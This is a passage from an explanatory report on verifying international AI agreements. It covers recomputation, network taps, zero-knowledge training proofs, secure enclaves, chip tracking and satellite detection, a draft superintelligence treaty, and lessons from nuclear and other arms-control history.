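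This works less well in practice because the traffic includes more than prompts and answers. Engineers log in, machines load files, and other customers may share the building. Cankaya does not know how much of this traffic B could reproduce and asks other engineers for help. Cankaya and colleagues also say that monitoring the outer cables is meant to stop the results of a hidden computation from getting out, and does not directly prevent the computation itself.

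A could therefore train a model in secret and keep it in the data centre until the agreement ended. One response is to make A erase its machines. B fills their memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces to confirm that the data has replaced whatever was there. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for their disks. Engineers have run only early tests, and they would still have to show that the machines were not keeping a copy elsewhere.

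B can also compare the work that A has declared with the chips' total capacity. If the declared answers account for only 60 per cent of what the chips could have done, but their power use suggests that they were busy all month, A needs to explain the difference. But estimates from power use are much less exact than recomputation. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of no more than 10 per cent error for its estimate of computing from power use. If the errors all ran in the same direction, an estimate that met this target could still miss the work of 10,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000.

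### Proving how a model was trained

A training run is a long sequence of steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. The prover has to show that it followed the agreed procedure at every step, although the verifier will examine only a few of them.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that the company commit to its code, data and starting weights before training. It would do this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole collection. The company could later prove that a batch belonged to the agreed data by revealing a short series of hashes, about 20 for a million batches. The verifier would not learn what was in the other batches.

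During the run, the chips would also hash some of their intermediate results, while taps recorded the traffic between servers. If the verifier later challenged a step, the company would repeat it on its own chips and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the result matched the earlier commitments. The proof would cover only randomly chosen parts of the calculation, which takes much less computation than proving all of it. Without the taps, the company could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.

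Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these changes would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give exactly the same result each time. The estimate does not include the cost of producing the proofs, and nobody has measured the total cost on a frontier run. The company would also need 81 terabytes of storage to keep the weights from just 100 training steps of a 405-billion-parameter model.

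Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. It would cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would exclude sparse models, which activate a small share of their weights at a time, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the best-known Chinese models. It would also exclude reinforcement learning, which contributes more and more to what frontier models can do. A treaty on training could not leave out sparse models or reinforcement learning for long, but the researchers think they can add both later without starting again.

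### Attestation, enclaves, proofs and sensors

Chips can supply some of this evidence through attestations signed with a secret key and through secure enclaves, which hide data even from the machine's owner. Both are far more convenient than a guarded room full of duplicate computers. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, which describes a pilot by Trask and colleagues with Anthropic and UK AISI, reports that running AI in an enclave reduces performance by less than 5 per cent.

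However, the verifier has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Nvidia's signature may satisfy a company that rents chips from a cloud provider, but China would have to consider that the American government might have obtained the signing keys or persuaded the manufacturer to change the hardware. Researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory can alter a processor in ways that are hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

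Enclaves also have ordinary security flaws. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) counts four vulnerabilities published in 2024 alone in SGX, Intel's enclave technology. It presents sampling and recomputation as an alternative that works well against lazy providers, because faking a result takes at least as much effort as computing it. This is less reassuring between governments, since a state that wants a secret model may be willing to spend more than an honest state would.

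Zero-knowledge proofs work without trusting the chip or showing the verifier's machines any private data. They are slow, but sampling makes them more useful than their reputation suggests. According to Cankaya, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 300 such checks would take about 67 hours. The usual estimate is much higher. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate of 18 days for a single 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for every token.

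Even with sampling, the older methods are impractical for training. Baker and colleagues put the overhead at about 500,000 times the original computation, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report. If a run had a million steps, proving 300 of them would take 150 times as much computation as the run itself. Existing systems also prove a simplified version of the arithmetic chips perform, which may be good enough to identify a model but does not show that a particular training step took place.

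| Method | What the two sides must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chip | The chip's designer, its factory and the safety of its signing keys | Low where chips support it; others may need replacing | Some versions are common; new chips built for verification could take six to ten years |
| Secure enclave | The same, plus whoever confirms the signatures | Under 5% of performance | Tried in tests of individual models |
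| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and proof software, plus an outside record tying the proof to the chips | Minutes for a short check of a mid-sized model; far more for training | Demonstrated up to 13 billion parameters; a training prototype may take three years |
| Taps and sensors outside the chip | Guards, correct installation and a secure place to recompute | Cankaya's target is below 10% of the hardware's price | The parts exist; engineers are building pilots |

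Taps and recomputation look like the best choice for rivals over the next few years, because both sides can inspect glass and cables more easily than a modern processor. Allies could reasonably start with enclaves, since they already buy the same chips and mainly want to protect commercial secrets.

### Six layers of evidence

Any one of these methods may fail, so Baker and colleagues recommend using several at once. Their RAND working paper, based on published research and 18 expert interviews, describes six layers. In principle, each could verify compliance by itself if a state built it fully.

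| Layer | Evidence | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips' own records of their activity | Designing features that withstand a state, confirming that finished chips match the design, and getting manufacturers to adopt them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Showing that the data fits only the declared work; building clusters that both sides can secure |
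| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Total activity, compared with declared work that the verifier partly recomputes | Predicting the power an honest job would use; spotting code or data made to fool recomputation; tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | How many people know about a violation, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Whether employees can lie without detection |
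| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages and computer espionage | Convincing third parties without revealing sources |

If each of the six layers had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98 per cent of the time. Real layers are less independent, because a government that frightens its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and a flaw in the room used for recomputation could affect both taps and sensors. The combination is still much better than any single layer, particularly because a cheat would have to get past both machines and people.

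The layers that depend on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on the unsolved problems. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, and they call for research funding, pilots and teams of attackers to test these answers. Harack and colleagues are similarly optimistic and conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some of these agreements could be verified with existing hardware, while others would first need major investment.

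*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more doubtful about showing that a data centre is not running a large training job. It expects several of the checks to become easier to evade as algorithms improve and training is spread over many locations. The disagreement is partly about time, because the optimists are judging what states could eventually build. A verification system that takes several years to install may face training methods that its designers never considered.

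All six layers are mainly for large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. This spares small companies and universities from inspection. It also leaves a gap, because someone who already has a dangerous model may need only a few chips to use it.

### The pilots so far

In their 2024 enclave test, Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, used public substitutes for the secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced UK AISI's secret questions. Trask and colleagues reported that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the material, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were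 all on the same call, and two governments that distrust each other would probably take much longer.

OpenMined's later *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* goes further, describing how AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with unreleased questions. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers. This is the strongest practical result so far for confidential testing. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

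However, the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chips to keep Google from looking inside them. Willing partners can accept that, but a rival state would want more assurance. The exercise let outsiders test a model confidentially. To verify a treaty, a government would also need evidence that Google's remaining chips served the same model or did no forbidden training.

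Recomputation is at an earlier stage. amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, but its description of the project gives no results. The firm is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory. Lucid Computing, a start-up, cites an assessment by amodo that the algorithms have advanced considerably, but most of the other work needed for a working system has not. The assessment rated the security of the recomputation servers, the installation of taps and the physical inspections as not on track, and found that nobody had started testing a recomputation system by attacking it.

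Lucid Computing plans to supply some of that missing evidence within 18 months. It is fitting verification equipment to two servers, with 16 Nvidia H100 chips between them, inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. The equipment is supposed to show where the chips are, how their operator uses them and which model they have loaded. Unlike the OpenMined pilots, the project pays a competent team to try to break the system while the servers do ordinary work. The institute decides how to attack it, and Lucid does not see the plan in advance.

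A data centre with 100,000 chips would be more than 6,000 times as large. Lucid says that nobody has solved the problem of scaling up and that its system will not be good enough for a treaty. The two sides have agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed, so governments would learn which claims they should not yet put in an agreement.

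## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A state could pass every check at its declared data centres and still train a forbidden model in a building that no inspector knows about. Another government therefore has to work out how many AI chips the state owns, look for places where it might keep any it hasn't declared, and get someone inside to check.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. It counts satellites, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers as national technical means, which a state can use to watch others without their consent. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the host country's permission. The last two methods, in which chips report their location or any forbidden use, need an agreement with the countries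 that make advanced chips.

How well each method works depends on the size of the hidden site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete draft treaty and ratings of methods for finding chips at sites of different sizes. The table gives the available ratings for one state checking another. Sizes are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

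| Method | What it can detect | Size of site | Consent needed | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Who bought chips, and how many | Very useful down to 16 chips | Manufacturers and sellers, or their governments | Smuggling; making its own chips |
| Customs and financial data | Unusual imports and payments | Large shipments and purchases | None from the suspected state | Shell companies; older chips |
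| Satellite images | Buildings, substations, cooling equipment, waste heat | Very useful from 10,000 chips; some use at 1,000 | None | Underground sites; releasing heat into water |
| Power monitoring | Unexplained electricity use | Very useful from 10,000 | None for espionage; the host's for meters | A site inside a power plant |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, diverted chips, false records | Very useful at any size | None | Small, secretive teams |
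| Human intelligence and interviews | Hidden sites; contradictions between accounts | Some use at any size | None for spies; the host's for formal interviews | Coaching or frightening staff |
| Data centre inspections | Number and type of chips, tampering, activity logs | Very useful from 100; some use at 16 | The host's | Hidden hardware; false logs |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory can make | A factory's whole output | The host's | A hidden factory |
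| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Some use at 16 to 100, with today's chips | Manufacturers' and owners' | Extracting a chip's secret key |

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends tracking chips first and searching for data centres second, and MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* repeats this advice. More than 80 per cent of data-centre power in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a search for data centres would lead inspectors to many irrelevant buildings, some of which hold government secrets. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the chips' finest circuits, so inspectors can estimate a factory's maximum output by counting its machines.

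After that, tracking chips mostly means comparing records. The number of chips delivered to a country, minus those it has exported or destroyed, should equal the number it declares. Suppose sales records show deliveries of 1 million chips and the country declares 970,000. The missing 30,000 could fill six secret sites of 5,000 chips each, but a 3 per cent error in the records would also explain the gap. Even accurate records would not show where the missing chips were.

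The first count of a country's chips would be the hardest. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would fill 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, and the range is too wide for an inspector to reconcile the chips declared with the chips supplied. China also makes some AI chips itself, which foreign sales records do not cover.

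New chips are easier to track because monitors can start at the factory. There is a precedent in a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which let inspectors watch the gates of certain former missile plants for up to 13 years, and weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Chips are much smaller than missiles, and it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip can do, so monitors would probably have to work inside the factory.

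Chips could also report where they are. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip can delay its reply to seem further away, but it cannot seem closer. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in its place. In 2024 the MIRI study estimated that chips secure enough for this were at least two years away. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and considered two to five more years the most relevant estimate. Inspectors could instead count chips by hand, and could start almost immediately.

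### Buildings, power and people

A site with 100,000 H100s would need roughly 120 megawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment. That much power would require substations and large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images, and would produce a great deal of heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

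High power use does not prove that a building contains AI chips, because aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts. A government could convert a smelter into a secret data centre without changing its electricity supply much, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to rule this out.

Employees can report chips and data centres that satellites miss. In the United States, people who report securities violations can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In 2018 three whistleblowers shared $83 million for information that led to Merrill Lynch's $415 million settlement in 2016 over its misuse of customers' money. An employee who reports a secret government project takes a much greater risk. The draft treaty would therefore ban retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, and offer asylum to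 whistleblowers and their families. It does not offer payment, because governments might see this as paying their citizens to defect.

The chance that someone reports a project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the probability that at least one does is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. Real employees' decisions are less independent than this, since one arrest may deter all the others from reporting.

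A state may also prevent employees from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews. If inspectors talk to everyone, a meeting does not identify anyone as an informant. The draft treaty would let researchers' own governments oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct, but few people would report their government in front of its officials.

### How many alerts are real?

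An inspector who enters a building can immediately tell whether it is a data centre. But governments will allow only a limited number of visits, so the other methods have to produce a short list of buildings to inspect.

Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings that could house a secret data centre, and five of them do. A satellite method flags 90 per cent of the secret sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the ordinary buildings. On average, it flags 4.5 of the five secret sites (5 × 0.9) and about 40 of the 1,995 ordinary buildings (1,995 × 0.02). Only about 10 per cent of the roughly 44 alerts are real, although the method classifies about 98 per cent of the buildings correctly.

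If the country had no secret sites, the same method would still produce 40 alerts, so the number of alerts is almost no help in judging whether the country is cheating. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year, so checking all 44 alerts would take more than two years. Inspectors who picked 20 at random would find only about two of the secret sites on average.

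A second source helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first source's. In the table, every source is assumed to be as accurate as the satellite method.

| Rule for sending inspectors | Secret sites flagged, of 5 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source raises an alert | 4.5 | 40 | 10% |
| Either of two sources does | 4.95 | 79 | 6% |
| Both of two sources do | 4.05 | 0.8 | 84% |
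| At least two of three sources do | 4.86 | 2.4 | 67% |

Requiring two sources to agree removes nearly all false alarms but misses almost one secret site in five. Requiring any two of three sources to agree finds more secret sites than relying on one source, and gives far fewer false alarms. This rule produces about seven alerts, which inspectors could check within a year.

This improvement depends on the two sources making independent errors. A smelter looks suspicious in both satellite heat images and electricity data. If half of the buildings that the satellite wrongly flagged also looked suspicious in the electricity data, 20 false alarms would remain and only 17 per cent of the alerts would be real. A government should therefore combine sources that go wrong for different reasons, such as a heat image and a record of missing chips.

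### What nuclear inspectors already do

The IAEA has decades of experience combining sources. It compares what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, satellite images and what other states tell it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's verification tools and recommends comparing sources in the same way for AI.

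Krawec assesses three of the 24 tools in detail, and these are the first three in the table. The other rows draw on nuclear practices that Wasil et al. and Scher et al. describe.

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of news, research, company announcements and social media | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | Yes. Researchers could build it without any state's consent |
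| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, for trade and research data beyond a state's duties | Extra reports from developers on computing, tests and audits | Partly. It depends on companies' willingness |
| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of the nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | In principle, but no international body can yet demand it |
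| Seals and cameras | Seals on equipment and cameras in data centres | Largely. They can show that someone moved a chip but not what it computed |
| Radiation sensors | None | No. Chips have no comparable signature |
| Satellite images | Images of possible data centres | Yes, for large sites |
| Inspections for undeclared material | Visits to suspected data centres | Only if states agree to admit inspectors |

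The open-source database would be the easiest to copy. The IAEA's software collects new material twice a day, labels it by country and facility, and uses AI to rank it by relevance. Analysts then correct the labels and discard what they do not need, which takes each of them between five minutes and an hour a day. A similar database for AI verification could help with false alarms, for instance by linking a suspicious building to a planning notice or a job advertisement, but it would reveal little about a project whose staff published nothing.

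Inventories are more promising in the long run than Krawec's low feasibility rating might suggest. The rating reflects the lack of an agency with the necessary powers. The technical task is in some ways easier than accounting for nuclear material, which can be a powder, a gas or a solution and has to be measured, because inspectors can count chips and check their serial numbers.

In other respects, AI is harder to monitor than nuclear material. A chip looks the same whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model, so an inventory of chips must be combined with checks on declared workloads. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model threefold each year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate.

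The IAEA also depends heavily on intelligence from member states, which helped it investigate undeclared enrichment in Iran and prompted its demand for a special inspection in North Korea. An AI agency would need similar help, and states would provide it only if they trusted the agency to protect their sources. The nuclear rules are a poor model for protecting whistleblowers because they contain no explicit safeguards for informants whose own governments retaliate against them.

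### A complete regime on paper

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues brings most of these methods together. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty, from May, gives three limits on training:

- A training run above 10²² FLOP needs monitoring and approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
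- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.
- Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal, apart from exceptions for purposes such as medicine.

Scher and colleagues kept the first and last of these limits in the version that appeared in July 2026. The limits are strict enough to ban a new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

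The treaty would also require owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At a realistic speed, these chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore carry out a run that should have had approval, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow.

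An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor their use and coordinate inspections. Countries would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction. The body would share everything it learned with the US and Chinese governments, which would also each do their own verification.

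States would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other national technical means, or to deliberately hide anything from them. Several nuclear treaties contain similar promises. Building a roof to conceal a data centre's heat would then be a violation, even if nobody found out what the chips inside had done.

The weakest part of the draft is its procedure for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country could respond, but that country would still not know what was in the building.

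The procedure may also be too slow. According to Scher and colleagues, 10,000 H100s would reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, and 1,000 would take about 12 days. A government that first asks for an explanation may wait five days for an answer, then needs the Council's agreement and up to another 24 hours for access. By then, a site with 10,000 H100s would have finished its training run. Because inspectors would often arrive too late to stop a run, the treaty has to prevent secret stocks of chips from forming.

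Even finding the existing chips would take longer than the treaty allows. The main text gives governments 120 days to locate and register every cluster above the limit. Under the more detailed plan in the appendix, they would register sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years to register the rest. The largest sites hold most of the chips, so the early steps would still cover most of them.

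False alarms would be particularly dangerous under this treaty. If a state had credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The Council would review such an attack, but the draft lets a state act first in an emergency. A government that relied on the single satellite method would be wrong about nine alerts in ten, so the draft would need to define "credible evidence" much more strictly.

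### Smaller sites and better methods

A state that expects others to look for one huge data centre can build many small ones. It could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 and connect them over long distances. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. According to MIRI's 2024 study, a state that had the chips could probably hide each of these sites. Training across many sites would be less efficient, but the study argued that even a 30 per cent higher cost would not deter a government that badly wanted the model. MIRI warned again in March 2026 that monitoring large data centres encourages cheats to spread their training across smaller ones.

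Dispersal has some disadvantages for the cheat. Twenty sites need more builders, technicians and guards than one, so more people could reveal the scheme, and inspectors who found one site might trace its connections to the others. The chips would still be missing from the sales records, which is the main reason to track chips as well as buildings.

Better technology makes undeclared projects easier to hide each year. Scher and colleagues used an estimate in 2025 that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. The 2024 study estimated that chips' computing per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year. If both trends continued for two years, a project that once needed 100,000 H100s and 120 megawatts would need the computing of about 11,000 H100s and roughly 5 megawatts. The project would no longer need a site that is easy to find by satellite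 and could use one that might pass for an ordinary data centre.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. After a similar discovery, inspectors could suddenly have to find sites much smaller than their methods were designed to detect. The technical body could lower the limit of 16 chips, perhaps to eight, but searches for such small clusters would extend to university laboratories and eventually people's homes.

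For this reason the draft treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training, better AI chips and training across scattered sites. These restrictions would be harder to verify than the limits on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers might be able to do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, whom governments could conceivably track through interviews and employment records. But they estimate that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

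These trends favour an early start, even with an imperfect system. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already managed. Baker recommended building an incomplete system first, with legal powers that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. A register of chip sales would be a good place to start, because every unrecorded sale makes the first count less reliable.

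## Why states resist being checked

Most ways of checking an AI agreement need the consent of the state under inspection, and a state may refuse even if it is complying. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors. The most bitter disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was then helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

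### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use Iraq and other cases to explain why states spend so much on weapons when they could agree to spend less. They conclude that the main obstacle is what inspectors would learn beyond whether a state is cheating. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove this fear by letting the other side inspect wherever it liked.

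In their model, state B might secretly arm while state A watches. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, B keeps the agreement if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, and *τ* is the chance that A notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most A can offer B for complying, *G* is what B would gain from success, and *k* is what the programme costs. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. For example, if *λ* is 10 per cent, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, A needs a 44 per cent chance of noticing. If *G* is 90 instead, A needs a 78 per cent chance.

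A's spies and satellites may give it a good enough chance of noticing a violation. If they do not, B has to admit inspectors, who could also learn things that would help A win a war or an arms race. Beyond a certain level of openness, A would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement, so B will not open up that far. Suppose that level is reached when inspections give A a 60 per cent chance of noticing a violation. The two states can still agree to limit the weapon worth 60, but not the one worth 90.

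In the model, states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether they were complying, however tempting the forbidden weapon was. This is a strong argument for technical methods that prove what chips computed without exposing a company's data. The argument may be weaker for AI than for missiles, because arming in the model only uses up resources, whereas developing AI also brings a country income and scientific progress. Both sides would therefore give up more by limiting it.

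The history of arms control mostly fits the theory. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. The British Admiralty accepted that it would miss small excesses in tonnage but expected to notice large ones, though Japan's oversized cruiser *Atago* suggests that the Admiralty was somewhat overconfident.

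The same powers failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them because it did not want anyone to see how little it had. The Admiralty warned in a 1932 paper that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. A government might similarly refuse an inspection of its data centres to hide a shortage of chips or electricity.

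Careful design can make inspections acceptable. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. For the 1987 treaty they instead proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides signed knowing that some cheating would remain possible.

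### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors had to visit sites because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy.

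A difference of four visits could matter a great deal. Suppose there were 100 ambiguous tremors a year, ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53 per cent chance. No seismologist could have told either government which chance was good enough, because that depended on how much doubt the government would accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

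Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same difficulty. Engineers can calculate how likely a random sample of checks is to expose cheating, but negotiators would still have to judge whether a 95 per cent chance of detection is enough, and whether it justifies what the other side might learn from the checks.

### Telling civil from military uses

Some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. If military uses are hard to recognise, inspectors need to look more closely. If the technology is also widely used, inspectors who look closely will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

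| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits, at first without inspections | Warships, aircraft and artillery: limits, checked by intelligence services or restricted inspections |
| **Military uses hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

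Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only arms control agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing body to verify it. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may be in a factory with many trade secrets. Technology was one obstacle, but states also quarrelled over export controls and over research on defences against biological attack.

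States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because they did not expect biological weapons to matter much. According to Harack and colleagues, the great powers thought it unlikely that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The same governments considered chemical weapons more useful, and refused to agree on them until they had worked out how to verify compliance, which took decades. A government that expects AI to determine which country is strongest will probably insist on verification too.

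A technology's position on the scales can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. At the time, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos and its space rockets had become larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement more to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think the change in the rockets mattered independently.

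Early satellites had narrow purposes, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but found no way to prove the shuttle was harmless without exposing other secrets. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

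### Where AI computing belongs

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to resemble civilian ones so closely that inspectors would need access to their inner workings, and AI to be part of so many weapons and products that no state would grant that access. The War on the Rocks article is less pessimistic about the computing used to train frontier models, which it places between missiles and biotechnology.

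Where AI computing falls on the first scale depends on what an agreement limits. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to recognise, but nobody can tell from the outside whether a bank or an intelligence agency is using them. If states banned only military models, inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each model, but if states limited every training run above a certain size, inspectors would only have to measure the runs.

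Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers could have verified a ban on all motor vehicles more easily than a ban on military ones, but they would also have lost civilian tractors and lorries. A limit on large training runs would also stop useful civilian work, though most of the economy would be unaffected.

AI computing scores poorly on the second scale under either kind of agreement. One cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so an inspector measuring a training run might learn about all of them. Governments can reduce this problem by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, as Harack and colleagues advise. This would be easiest for centres that have not yet been built.

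For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour rather than capabilities. A state can often observe what an AI agent did to its computers without seeing how the developer trained it. But they acknowledge that the state can then respond only after the damage is done. Waiting may be acceptable for a break-in at a government website, but it would be a poor way to deal with a model that could help to start an epidemic.

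### Better monitoring also reveals more

Better detection technology can worsen the conflict between openness and security, although people often expect it to ease that conflict by replacing inspectors with sensors. War on the Rocks notes that satellites and automated analysis can detect more without anyone entering a building, but that the same analysis can extract more from whatever a state discloses.

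The article tests this on an agreement between the United States and China that would not limit AI. Each side would declare training runs above a certain size beforehand and let the other monitor them, so that neither was surprised by a sudden advance. A joint secretariat would compare records from the chips with lists of hardware and other evidence. If something looked wrong, it would request managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets.

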